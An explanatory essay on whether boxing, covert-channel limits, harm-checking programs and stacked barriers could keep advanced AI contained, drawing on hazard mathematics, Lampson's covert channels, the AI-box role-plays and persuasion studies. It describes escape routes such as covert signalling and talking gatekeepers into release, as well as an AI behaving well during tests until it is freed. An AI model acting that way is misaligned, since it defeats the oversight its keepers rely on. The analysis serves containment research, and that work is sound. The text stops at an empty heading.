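# Can a barrier or a safe distance protect humans from advanced AI?

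## What it means for a barrier to hold over the long term

A barrier against advanced AI is anything meant to stop an AI system's harmful effects from reaching humans. It can be a sealed computer, a program that checks each action before the AI carries it out, a border between land for machines and land for living things, the distance between planets or stars, or a law that delays stronger systems. Vernor Vinge and David Chalmers doubted early on that a sealed computer could stay sealed. Containment, or boxing, is the narrower practice of keeping an AI inside a restricted environment, so that it can affect the outside only through permitted channels.

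A barrier is appealing partly because it seems to require less than controlling an AI does. People can rely on one without understanding the AI behind it or giving it good goals. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, humans might keep control of what they care about, such as their food supply, without directly controlling any AI. Writers disagree about how long such an arrangement could last. Some think every barrier against a powerful enough AI eventually fails. Others reply that a barrier could last a very long time, or that it only has to last until something better is ready.

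### AGI and superintelligence

Whether a barrier holds over the long term depends largely on how capable the AI behind it is. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines superintelligence more strictly, as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. The difference matters because a team of human guards might match a system that outthinks any one person, but would have little hope against one that outthinks whole institutions.

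By late 2026, according to Genewein and colleagues, AI systems had translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks and found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel that let a user gain higher privileges. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the skills useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that six leading models were tried on the everyday tasks of the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, but *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that there is no generally accepted test for it.

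### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who says a barrier "won't work" may mean that it will probably fail. This is a forecast about one barrier over one period, so a person can accept it for a sealed computer and reject it for a colony on Mars. Or the speaker may mean, without predicting when, that the barrier must fail eventually, because its chance of still holding shrinks to zero over unlimited time. The strongest claim is that no barrier is possible in principle, because logic or physical law rules out every one, however much skill or money people have.

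Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues in Progressive Charlestown's *Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2024) that people cannot find a safe design for superintelligence because "no such design is possible, it doesn't exist". In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's distinction between a proof of impossibility from stated axioms and the looser "I can't see any way to do that", and says that he is seeking the proof. He also quotes Yudkowsky's warning that such claims cover every approach anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample disproves them.

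Yampolskiy concludes in that paper that people can hope for "Safer AI" but never for AI that is 100% safe. A defender of barriers can grant this. It means that every barrier has some chance of failing in every year. Some arithmetic shows why it doesn't follow that every barrier must eventually fail.

### Hazard and cumulative hazard

The hazard rate is the chance that a barrier that has held so far will fail in a given year. At a constant rate of 0.1%, an illustrative figure (nobody has measured one for AI), a barrier has about a 90% chance of lasting a century, a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years, and a 0.005% chance of lasting 10,000 years. In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) asks what anything, from the data on a hard drive to a civilisation, would need in order to survive forever, and starts with the case of a constant yearly risk above zero, where the chance of lasting forever is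 exactly zero. Lowering the constant rate only delays the expected failure. A billion years contains ten million centuries, as the essay *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* notes, so an even chance of lasting that long would require a risk per century of about one in 14 million.

The result changes if the hazard falls over time. The cumulative hazard, *H*, is the sum of the yearly hazards, and the chance that the barrier holds throughout is *e*<sup>−*H*</sup>, where *e* is about 2.718. That chance is 37% if *H* is 1 and 93% if *H* is 0.07. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses the same formula for the survival of civilisation and concludes that lasting survival is possible if and only if the cumulative hazard is finite.

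Suppose the annual hazard starts at 0.1% and halves every 50 years. The sum over all future time is 0.001 × 50 / ln 2, or about 0.07, so the barrier has a 93% chance of holding forever. It could fail in any year, but the total risk over all future time is the same as for about 72 years at the starting rate.

The hazard could instead fall more slowly, as 0.1% divided by (1 + *t*/50), where *t* is the number of years elapsed. This also halves in the first 50 years, but the next halving takes 100 years and the one after it 200. Each halving period adds about 0.035 to the sum, so the sum grows without limit and the barrier must fail eventually. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, place the boundary at this rate of decline, because the total risk is infinite if the risk falls in proportion to 1/*t* but finite if it falls as any higher power of 1/*t*.

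| Hazard, starting at 0.1% a year | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | about 0 | 0 |
| Falls as 1/(1 + *t*/50) | 95% | 86% | 77% | 61% | 0 |
| Halves every 50 years | 95% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% |

Under the slowly falling hazard, the barrier is certain to fail eventually, but the chance that it still stands takes about 52 million years to drop below one half. Eventual failure can therefore be certain and still have no practical importance. The two falling hazards are also almost identical over the first century, so a hundred years without a breach would give an observer almost no evidence about which one applied. Settling whether a barrier is permanent requires an explanation of why the hazard is falling, as well as a clean record.

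Years may also be the wrong thing to count. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of AI development, divides the hazard into state risk and step risk. State risk builds up every month that an AI of a given ability is in use. Step risk comes with each gain in ability, however slowly the gain arrives. For barriers, this means that an AI whose owners stop improving it adds only state risk, while each upgrade adds step risk as well. In the model, safety research also builds up knowledge that lowers every later hazard. In a scenario that assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, moving computing power from customers to safety research, much of it early, lowers the chance to 51%. That roughly halves the cumulative hazard, though the 75% figure is a judgment rather than a measurement.

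All of this treats the first failure as final, which is too harsh for some barriers. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) insist that the failure of a barrier, the spread of the harm and the loss of any way to recover are separate events, and that each needs its own argument. If people could repair nine out of ten breaches before lasting harm occurred, a breach rate of 0.1% a year would give a final failure rate of 0.01% a year, and the chance of getting through 1,000 years would rise from 37% to 90%. Yampolskiy denies that superintelligence would allow a second chance. The chance of recovery depends on the particular barrier, since an escaped program that can copy itself is much harder to contain again than a machine that has crossed a border.

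### Many AIs and stacked barriers

So far we have considered one AI behind one barrier. If there are *N* AIs, each in its own box, and any escape counts as failure, the hazard is about *N* times as large, as long as the total stays small. With a hundred AIs, each with a 0.1% chance of escaping per year, the chance of a breach is nearly 10% a year and reaches even odds within seven years. Even if each box's hazard halves every 50 years, the cumulative hazard is 7.2, compared with 0.07 for a single box, and the chance that all hundred hold forever is below 0.1%.

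The number of AIs will probably grow. If it doubles every 50 years while the hazard per box halves, the total hazard never falls. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines more and better chips with more efficient programs, grows about tenfold a year. If that continued for ten more years, it would be possible to run more AI instances for every one today than there are people on Earth. Many of those would be copies sharing one box, so *N* need not rise nearly as fast, though it would still rise. Multiplying the hazard per box by the number of boxes also assumes that the boxes fail independently. If a single flaw opens all hundred, a breach is about as likely as it would be with one box, but much worse.

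Stacking several barriers around the same AI helps the defender, provided the barriers fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, they all fail together one time in ten, so ten techniques protect no better than one.

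Even a small shared weakness can make two barriers much more likely to fail together. Suppose two walls each have a 0.1% chance of failing in any given year, and guards repair any failed wall before the year ends. If the walls fail independently, both will fail in the same year about once in a million years. If a tenth of each wall's failures instead come from a cause that brings down both, such as a bribed guard with both keys, the chance of a joint failure rises about a hundredfold, to one in 10,000 a year, and the shared cause accounts for nearly all of the risk.

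Adding independent layers over time can give a barrier that would otherwise eventually fail a good chance of lasting forever. Sandberg and Armstrong showed this for backup copies of a person or a file, and the same mathematics applies to walls. The number of layers has to keep growing, but only in proportion to the logarithm of time, which is extremely slow. If each layer fails one year in ten and is promptly replaced, this schedule would call for about ten layers after a million years. If the hazard of each layer is already falling as 1/*t*, one additional layer is enough.

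Extra copies or barriers help less when a single cause can defeat them all. Eubanks gives the example of a giant comet that destroys every copy at once. If such an event has any constant yearly chance of happening, the chance of lasting forever falls back to zero, however many copies there are. Sandberg and Armstrong expect such common causes to dominate in practice. With AI, the obvious common cause is the AI itself. A system that can find a hole in one barrier may find one in the next by the same means, particularly if the same people designed both. Dung and Mai list sudden jumps in AI ability among the conditions that could defeat several techniques together, and they tentatively find that the seven techniques they compared share many weaknesses. Most of those are methods of training AI rather than barriers, so this finding is only a reason to suspect that stacked barriers share weaknesses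 too.

### The perpetual safety machine

Yampolskiy's best-known argument is a claim about the hazard curve, though he doesn't use that term. In June 2024 Lex Fridman asked him on his podcast how likely superintelligent AI was to destroy human civilisation within a hundred years. According to the podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he compared controlling such a system to "creating a perpetual safety machine" and said this was impossible, like a perpetual motion machine. He makes the same comparison in an interview with Info-Tech Research Group and puts the chances "close to zero".

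Yampolskiy gave Fridman three reasons to expect defenses to fail eventually. The systems keep learning and eventually modify themselves, they keep meeting new surroundings and ill-intentioned people, and a defender has to cover everything while an attacker needs only one hole. He says defenders can "keep up for a while", until the gap in ability grows too wide. His argument implies that safety established for one version of the AI does not carry over to the next, and that the yearly risk never falls fast enough for its sum over time to stay finite. He applies this to containment as well as to the AI's goals, and describes restricted environments and off switches as temporary measures at best.

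His argument does not fully support the analogy with perpetual motion. Perpetual motion is impossible because conservation of energy applies to every possible machine, but probability theory has no comparable law against lasting safety. Eubanks constructs families of cases in which risk falls fast enough to leave some chance of surviving forever, and finds "no mathematical objection to surviving for indefinitely long periods". The argument therefore needs a further premise showing that the risk from AI in particular cannot fall that quickly.

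*Designing for perpetual control* argues that a machine that keeps learning keeps changing, that only a tiny fraction of the paths open to it may be safe for humans, and that contact with the world degrades its intended functioning, much as friction drains energy from a motor. Substrate-needs convergence, the theory that self-sustaining machines will be selected to remake the environment for their own material needs, is a more developed version of this argument. A reader of the essay objected that humanity is also a learning system that never stops changing, so the same logic would apply to humans left to themselves. The objection is fair. It doesn't show that any barrier would hold, but it does mean that the argument needs to explain what is special about machines.

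A more modest version of Yampolskiy's claim still holds. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a protective factor, 1/(1 + *t*)², which improves rapidly with time *t*. If technology grows less than proportionally to time, the cumulative hazard is finite. If it grows proportionally to time or faster, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the protection eventually fails, even though it keeps improving. If we replace technology with an AI's ability, this is the race Yampolskiy expects defenders to lose. He may well be right about an AI whose ability grows without limit, but the example doesn't apply to an AI that people have stopped improving or one that has reached physical limits.

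What a defender has to show depends on how long the barrier is supposed to last. For a fixed period, the defender only has to show that the cumulative hazard stays small. A 90% chance of holding for 1,000 years requires an average hazard of about one in 10,000 a year, combined across all the AIs. To claim permanence, the defender has to identify something that makes the combined hazard fall faster than 1/*t*, even as the AIs grow in number and ability, and rule out any constant hazard from a shared cause of failure. Strict permanence is probably too much to ask of anything. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the chance of natural catastrophes causing human extinction is below one in 870,000 a year. A barrier with a hazard well below that would add little to the dangers people already live with, even if it were certain to fail eventually.

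## A sealed computer with people at the door

The oldest proposal for a barrier is to run the AI on a computer with no connection to anything else, ask it questions, and let only the answers out. The engineer Eric Drexler defended a version of this in the 1980s. He thought people could confine a superhuman machine, examine its results and use them safely. Disconnecting the computer is the easy part, and most of the debate since then has been about the answers and the people who read them.

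### A prisoner who thinks faster

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge replied to Drexler in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that confinement is "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being imprisoned at home, with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that within a few years of their own time the prisoners could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

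If an AI thinks a million times faster than the people guarding it, it can do a year's worth of human thinking in about 32 seconds. A guard who spends ten seconds typing a reply gives it the equivalent of nearly four months to plan its next message, and an eight-hour shift gives it about 900 years.

A sealed AI could cause harm without anyone releasing it. Its keepers might ask for a better battery, build the one it designs, and find that the battery does something they didn't foresee. Even keepers who are determined never to release the AI are therefore still at risk, unless they also refuse any advice that people can't fully understand.

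Vinge himself gave an example that exposes a weakness in this analogy, though. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand dog years, would arrive at any human insight. Presumably it wouldn't, so speed doesn't help a prisoner who can't have the idea needed to escape. Vinge concluded that a mind of higher quality would differ profoundly from one that is merely fast. His example is mildly reassuring for people confining an AI that is only fast.

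The sealed AI also can't learn about the people guarding it any faster than they respond. If they exchange one page a day with it, it sees 365 of their reactions a year, even if it does centuries' worth of thinking about each one. Designing a battery with a hidden function is also hard without experiments. Nobody knows how far extra thinking can make up for missing observations.

### Leakproof or useful

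In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered a stricter version, in which people would first create advanced AI inside a simulated world whose laws let nothing inside act on anything outside. He concluded that a truly leakproof world is impossible, or at least pointless, because people must observe it to get anything from it, and whatever they observe affects them. An AI that understood its observers could behave in ways that led them to let it out, without exchanging a word with them.

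Chalmers inferred that information must not leak in either. He said the keepers should not talk to the AI or give it facts about humans, and they should keep quirks out of the simulated world, since each quirk is a clue about its designers. He expected even this to fail against a mind far beyond the human level, but he thought it could give people an initial period to observe weaker systems. Today's developers break this condition from the start, because they train their models on enormous amounts of human writing, which gives the models a great deal of information about people.

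If nothing the AI produces reaches people, it is useless to them. If something does reach them, the AI has a way to affect them and the box isn't sealed. So no useful box is perfectly isolated, but it doesn't follow that every useful box must fail. That would also require any channel wide enough to be useful to be wide enough for an escape.

That premise is false for very narrow channels. In slides on containment, the computer scientist James Babcock describes the strictest possible policy as asking the AI a small number of multiple-choice questions, which leaves no room to hide messages or tricks. Ten questions with four options each yield 20 bits, less than three typed characters, and about a million possible sets of answers. If the keepers write the options themselves and could accept the results of acting on any combination, a hostile AI, however intelligent, can do no more harm than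 picking the worst combination. The keepers do have to choose their questions sensibly and avoid ones like "Should we connect you to the internet?"

Even a single bit of output can be useful. Suppose the AI has to decide whether a mathematical conjecture is true and supply a proof that a small, simple program can check. Once the program has checked the proof, the keepers could destroy it unread and keep only the verdict, which might settle a question people had worked on for a century. They would not learn why the conjecture is true or false. A one-bit limit would also rule out most of what companies want from AI, such as new drugs and working software, which require long answers whose effects are hard to foresee.

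So the dilemma is a trade-off whose terms depend on what people ask for. It is weaker than a mathematical result such as the undecidability theorem, which critics cite against programs that check for harm. Keepers can choose a narrow channel if they are willing to keep it that way.

Vinge argued that rules strict enough to make an AI safe would also make it clearly less able than unrestricted versions, so competition would favour the more dangerous ones. He was discussing rules built into the AI's mind, but the argument also applies to a company that lets its AI answer only multiple-choice questions while its rivals sell one that writes programs. I suspect competition is a bigger threat to most boxes than an ingenious escape.

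### Channels that nobody designed

A narrow official channel helps only if there are no other channels. Computer scientists faced this problem long before there was an AI to contain. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data without the program sending that data to its own owner.

Some of the leaks Lampson listed are obvious, such as a program saving data to a file that its owner collects later, but others are much stranger. A program can encode data in the bill for its services. It can open and close a file that a cooperating program keeps trying to open, so that "locked" means one and "unlocked" means zero. It can also switch between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, while the cooperating program reads the message from changes in the shared machine's performance. This last channel is noisy, but Lampson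 pointed out that a suitable code gets the message through however small the effect is, as long as it isn't zero.

He used the term "covert channels" for paths like these, which nobody intended to carry information. In an example from IAI's *The AI containment problem*, an AI system that controls its processor's cooling fan could use the fan to send Morse code.

Lampson was fairly hopeful about blocking the channels he knew of. The operating system could slow a program down or add meaningless disk activity until its visible behaviour matched a pattern the customer had set in advance. But he doubted that there was any rigorous way to find every channel in even a moderately complex system. He also warned that blocking could be inefficient, and suggested that a customer who could accept some leakage might limit the channels' capacity instead. Two years later Steven Lipner was more pessimistic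 about performance. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, he concluded that closing covert channels seems to impose an "unreasonable performance penalty".

The US government later quantified how much leakage it would tolerate. In its criteria for trusted computer systems, the Department of Defense (1985) called a covert channel's capacity high above 100 bits a second, about the speed of many computer terminals at the time. It considered channels below one bit a second acceptable in most settings, given the potentially large cost of narrowing them further. It also wanted systems to be able, wherever possible, to audit the use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds.

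A channel running at exactly 0.1 bits a second would therefore fall outside even the request for an audit. In a year, or about 31.6 million seconds, it would carry about 3.2 million bits. That is roughly 400,000 characters of plain text, the length of a fairly short novel.

| Leak rate | Status under the 1985 criteria | Total in a year | Time to leak a 256-bit encryption key | Time to leak one terabyte |
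|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bits a second | Auditing wanted above this rate | 3.2 million bits | 43 minutes | 2.5 million years |
| 1 bit a second | Acceptable below this rate in most settings | 32 million bits | 4 minutes | 250,000 years |
| 100 bits a second | High above this rate | 3.2 billion bits | 3 seconds | 2,500 years |

How alarming these rates are depends on what the AI is trying to get out. An AI that fills, say, a terabyte could not copy itself through any of these channels in a human lifetime, and thinking faster would not raise the rates. It could send out a password or an encryption key within an hour. Sending a hostile program of a few hundred kilobytes would take a year or less even at the slowest rate, so the slow rate would not protect people if the box had to hold for a century.

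However, a covert channel works only if there is a listener who knows the code. In Lampson's example, the dishonest owner had supplied the program and was waiting for the data. A lone AI on an isolated machine has no such partner and would first have to recruit one through the official channel. The danger is much greater if many AIs share the same hardware, especially if they are copies that could work out the same code independently.

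Lampson also required a confined program to have no memory between one run and the next. For an AI, this would mean wiping its memory after each session. A fresh copy would then have no record of which part of a long message earlier copies had already sent, unless something in the question, such as the date, indicated it. The AI would also lose everything its keepers had told it. Without a measure like this, a steady leak adds up over time, as the risk from a constant hazard does, so a rate that is tolerable for a year eventually becomes intolerable.

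### Role-plays with a human gatekeeper

Even a machine with no covert channels would have somebody reading the screen. Yudkowsky argued that how secure the box was hardly mattered, because an AI much smarter than its keeper would make the keeper want to release it. When people replied that they could always refuse, he offered to play the AI himself in a private text chat.

The other player, the gatekeeper, had to keep talking for at least two hours but could refuse for any reason. If the gatekeeper held out, Yudkowsky paid a small sum. He played Nathan Russell for $10 in March 2002 and David McFadzean for $20 that July, and both let him out.

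Yudkowsky wrote down fuller rules after the second game and says he had followed his side of them in both. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words that release the AI doesn't count. But the AI player decides the results of any test the gatekeeper runs within the story, so a promised cancer cure works if the AI player says it does. Neither player may reveal anything but the outcome unless both agree. Yudkowsky wanted this secrecy because he thought readers of a transcript would tell themselves they would never have fallen for it.

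In a passage quoted in *AI-box experiment*, Yudkowsky recalls that people then began to offer larger stakes, in the thousands of dollars, and that he played three more games, won the first, lost the next two and stopped. Five games are far too few to show whether gatekeepers hold out better when they have more to lose. If his three wins had fallen at random among the five games, he would still have won both of the first two 30% of the time.

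Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". They count against the claim that people who feel certain they would refuse can rely on that feeling. Five games with volunteers aren't enough to establish a failure rate. Without transcripts, nobody can tell whether the winning argument would work on a trained guard or whether it depended on the gatekeeper's interest in a good game.

The rules also differ from a real box, in some ways favouring the gatekeeper and in others the AI. A human played the AI, and the rules excluded the most plausible ways out, such as a blueprint with a hidden purpose or a janitor with a phone. But a real gatekeeper could stop talking, sleep on it and ask colleagues, as a commenter on *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* pointed out. The AI player lost that game, and the gatekeeper found it uninteresting. In *I played the AI box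 game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, the AI player won.

### Measured persuasion

There is now much better evidence on AI persuasion, although none of it involves an AI in a box. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first experiment, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a non-political chat.

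The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. As a group they chose the policies they expected to argue best, and each spent about eight paid hours on research. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more than they did. The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. In a later experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised 21 pence more per person and professional fundraisers raised about 7 pence more.

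The most useful result for anyone designing a box is that the AI did no better than the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly human length and speed. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Under the limit, it also made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Keepers could impose the same limit on a boxed AI fairly easily. They would still face a persuader as good as a champion debater, though, and the study limited only what the AI wrote, which is quite different from limiting how well it can think.

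The participants were also poor judges of honesty. Whether they felt that a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false, with a correlation of 0.05. A keeper's impression that the AI is truthful is therefore very weak evidence that it is.

Time did more to protect them. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If a decision to release an AI had to stand for a year before taking effect, and people who had never spoken to the AI had to confirm it, most of the effect of any one conversation might wear off before the release. This assumes the AI can't renew the effect by talking to the same keepers every day.

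The AI might instead persuade them gradually. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks of normal use, the researchers instructed it to argue quietly against some users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. Other users kept an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation.

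Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. The first effect is too small to distinguish from zero, partly because the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten targeted users never encountered it. Targeted users as a group were also slightly more likely than others to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

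A keeper who uses a boxed AI for routine work, and ends the session whenever the AI mentions its confinement, is in something like the quiet condition. A keeper whose job is to discuss whether the AI is safe to release is in the open condition, where the effect was ten times larger. That is a reason to give the two jobs to different people. Separating the jobs doesn't protect against Vinge's "helpful advice", where the danger comes from the work itself and the keepers never change their minds about release.

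Changing a stranger's opinion about a benefit payment is also much easier than getting a guard to break a rule, and we can infer little from a 14-point shift in average agreement about how often a guard would do it. These experiments show roughly how persuasive AI already is, but they don't establish an upper limit on how persuasive a superintelligence could be.

### The case for a box that holds for a while

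Defenders of boxing accept much of this. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, all then at Oxford, examined an Oracle AI, a confined system that can only answer questions. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* concedes that people remain vulnerable to traps and social engineering, and that they may become dependent on the system. It argues that an oracle is still "strictly safer" than a general AI, and that people can add many more precautions.

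The comparison is right for a given AI. With an internet connection and a robot body, it could do any harm it could do by answering questions, and more. But the ranking could reverse if the box made people careless. A company that trusts its box might run a far more capable system inside it than it would run in the open, or check the system's advice less before following it.

Even if nobody plans to keep an AI in a box, developers also need a safe place to test a new system before they release it. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) points out that the test itself may be unsafe. An AI at or above the human level could have incentives to tamper with the test environment, copy itself onto the internet or talk its operators into something dangerous. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) followed with guidelines for containers that guard against information leaks, social engineering and cyberattacks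 from inside.

Containing an AI during testing is far easier than imprisoning it permanently. A covert channel of 0.1 bits a second leaks about 120,000 bits in two weeks of testing, or some 15,000 characters. That is enough for several passwords, so the keepers would have to change them, but the amount is small and known. The keepers can also limit what they read. Babcock advises that information is safer when the AI controls it less directly, and that publishing an output is much riskier than showing it to the developers.

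Yampolskiy co-wrote those guidelines and also thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. These positions are consistent. In *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011), an earlier reply to Chalmers, he proposed a protocol for more secure confinement but claimed only that it "might delay" the harm while people enjoyed some of the benefits.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who went on to run AI at Microsoft, gives containment a larger role. He argues that it has to come before alignment, the work of giving an AI good goals, because people can't steer a system they can't control. The order makes sense as engineering, since it is much easier to check a computer's network connection than an AI's goals. But someone still has to do the alignment work while containment holds, and the time for that may be getting shorter. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026,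 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

How long a box can contain an AI depends mostly on what its owners want from the AI. The known escape routes look manageable if the AI is boxed for a few weeks of testing, is not far above human level, gives only short answers, and cannot be released by any one person. If thousands of people consulted a boxed superintelligence every day, the box would have to stay secure whichever pieces of its advice they acted on, for as long as they kept consulting it.

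After a successful test, the keepers also have to decide whether to let the AI out. They will want to know how it would behave outside, but all their evidence comes from inside. An AI that wanted to get out would have good reason to behave well until it did.

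## A program that checks for harm before the AI acts

An AI's good behaviour during a test is weak evidence that it is safe, but because the AI is a program, its operators could inspect its code instead. Suppose a checker read the code and the AI's current input, determined what the AI would do, and let it run only if no human would be harmed. If the checker never made a mistake, the operators would hardly need the sealed computer.

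*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that nobody can build a program that checks perfectly for harm. It is the best-known mathematical argument that containing an AI is impossible in principle. Its central theorem is sound, but people disagree about what follows from it.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish, such as one that adds two numbers, and others run forever, such as one that counts upwards from one with no instruction to stop. The halting problem is to find a method that correctly determines, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish. Running the program isn't enough, because one that is still going after a year might still finish later.

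In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no such method exists. If we had a perfect halting-checker, we could use it to write a program called Contrary. Contrary takes the text of any program and runs the checker to find out whether that program would finish if given its own text as input. If the checker answers "finishes", Contrary runs forever, and if it answers "runs forever", Contrary stops. When we give Contrary its own text, the checker has to predict what Contrary will do, and Contrary does the opposite. The checker is wrong whichever answer it gives, so it can't be perfect.

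Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in 1953. By Rice's theorem, if a yes-or-no question about what a program does has the answer yes for some programs and no for others, no method can answer it correctly for all programs. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of whether an AI agent ever takes an action outside its allowed set. The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as its length, and a computer can answer these easily.

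### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues prove the case of harm directly, using a short program called HaltHarm. It takes any program *T* and input *I*, and runs *T* on *I* in isolation, so that *T* can't affect the outside world. HaltHarm then runs a routine that harms humans, but it never reaches that routine if *T* runs forever. It therefore harms humans if and only if *T* finishes.

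Suppose we had a perfect harm-checker. To find out whether a program finishes, we could put it inside HaltHarm and give the combination to the harm-checker, without running the program. The answer "harmful" would mean that the program finishes, and "harmless" would mean that it runs forever. This would work for every program and every input, so the harm-checker would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can do that, so a perfect harm-checker can't exist.

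The programs that defeat a checker can be short and easy to read. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and takes a forbidden action, opening a safe, if it finds a number that is not the sum of two primes. The program is harmless exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians had not settled when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. Nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, so running the program for a while wouldn't show whether it is harmless. If it is harmful, somebody who watches for long enough will see it open the safe, but no amount of watching can prove that it never will.

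### What the proof leaves open

Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no checker is right about every program. They did not prove that any particular AI is impossible to check. They note that, similarly, people can predict the behavior of many individual programs despite the halting problem.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at the University of Cambridge, based its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) on this difference. The response gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes, which anybody can see is safe. Similarly, no method can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers only need to understand the particular programs they use, and they can write those programs to be easier to verify.

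Alfonseca and colleagues had tried to close this gap by assuming that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any program on any input, and that its programming language contains at least one operation that harms humans. Checking the superintelligence would then mean checking every program it might run. CSER answers that people could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, since the problems they want it to solve aren't arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper can also work through any program step by step, but we don't conclude from this that people are unpredictable in principle.

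CSER has the stronger argument. The assumption is too weak even for an AI that can run any program, since HaltHarm is dangerous only because its programmer put a harmful routine after the simulation. A machine that could simulate every program but could not carry out the harmful routine would be safe on every input, and its operators could establish this without predicting any of the simulations. Ensuring that a capable AI has no means of causing harm is much harder, because even its advice might be harmful, but this difficulty concerns people and the world and is unrelated to the halting problem.

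Alfonseca and colleagues also argue that formal verification (proving mathematically that a program meets its specification) works only for highly restricted programs. They think such programs could never help with problems like epidemics, poverty and climate change. They may be right, but their theorem doesn't show it, because it doesn't address how useful the best verifiable AI would be.

One of their examples is now out of date. To show how hard prediction is in practice, they pointed to Turing machines, the simple abstract computers that Turing used in his proof. About 40 machines with only five internal states seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved that they did. In July 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the remaining cases. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) lists all 181,385,789 five-state machines that needed checking and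 whether each one halts, with a computer-verified proof.

No general method exists, so the collaboration's members wrote many specialised programs. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes how each program recognised one kind of endless behaviour and returned "unknown" for everything else. Any AI is far bigger than a five-state machine, and Alfonseca and colleagues are right that the methods have to become more complex without limit as the machines grow. Still, people can make a lot of progress on an undecidable problem by working through the cases they care about.

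The journal version is also more cautious than the first draft. In the 2016 preprint of *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, the heading above the proof was "Containment is incomputable". In the 2021 version, Alfonseca and colleagues changed it to "Total containment is incomputable" and added that in the best case people would face "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". A defender of barriers could accept that if the error rate kept falling fast enough.

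However, a checker that rarely errs on typical programs can still fail if an AI chooses which program to submit. Pérez-Acle tested both situations. Of 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6% were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps caught every one known to be unsafe. Pérez-Acle then tried eight checkers against programs written to defeat them. Each program ran the checker on itself and did the opposite of what the checker predicted. Seven checkers took shortcuts, such as running the program for half the allowed time or searching its text for the forbidden operation, and all seven were wrong every time. The eighth ran the program for the full time allowed and was always right.

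### AIs that always stop

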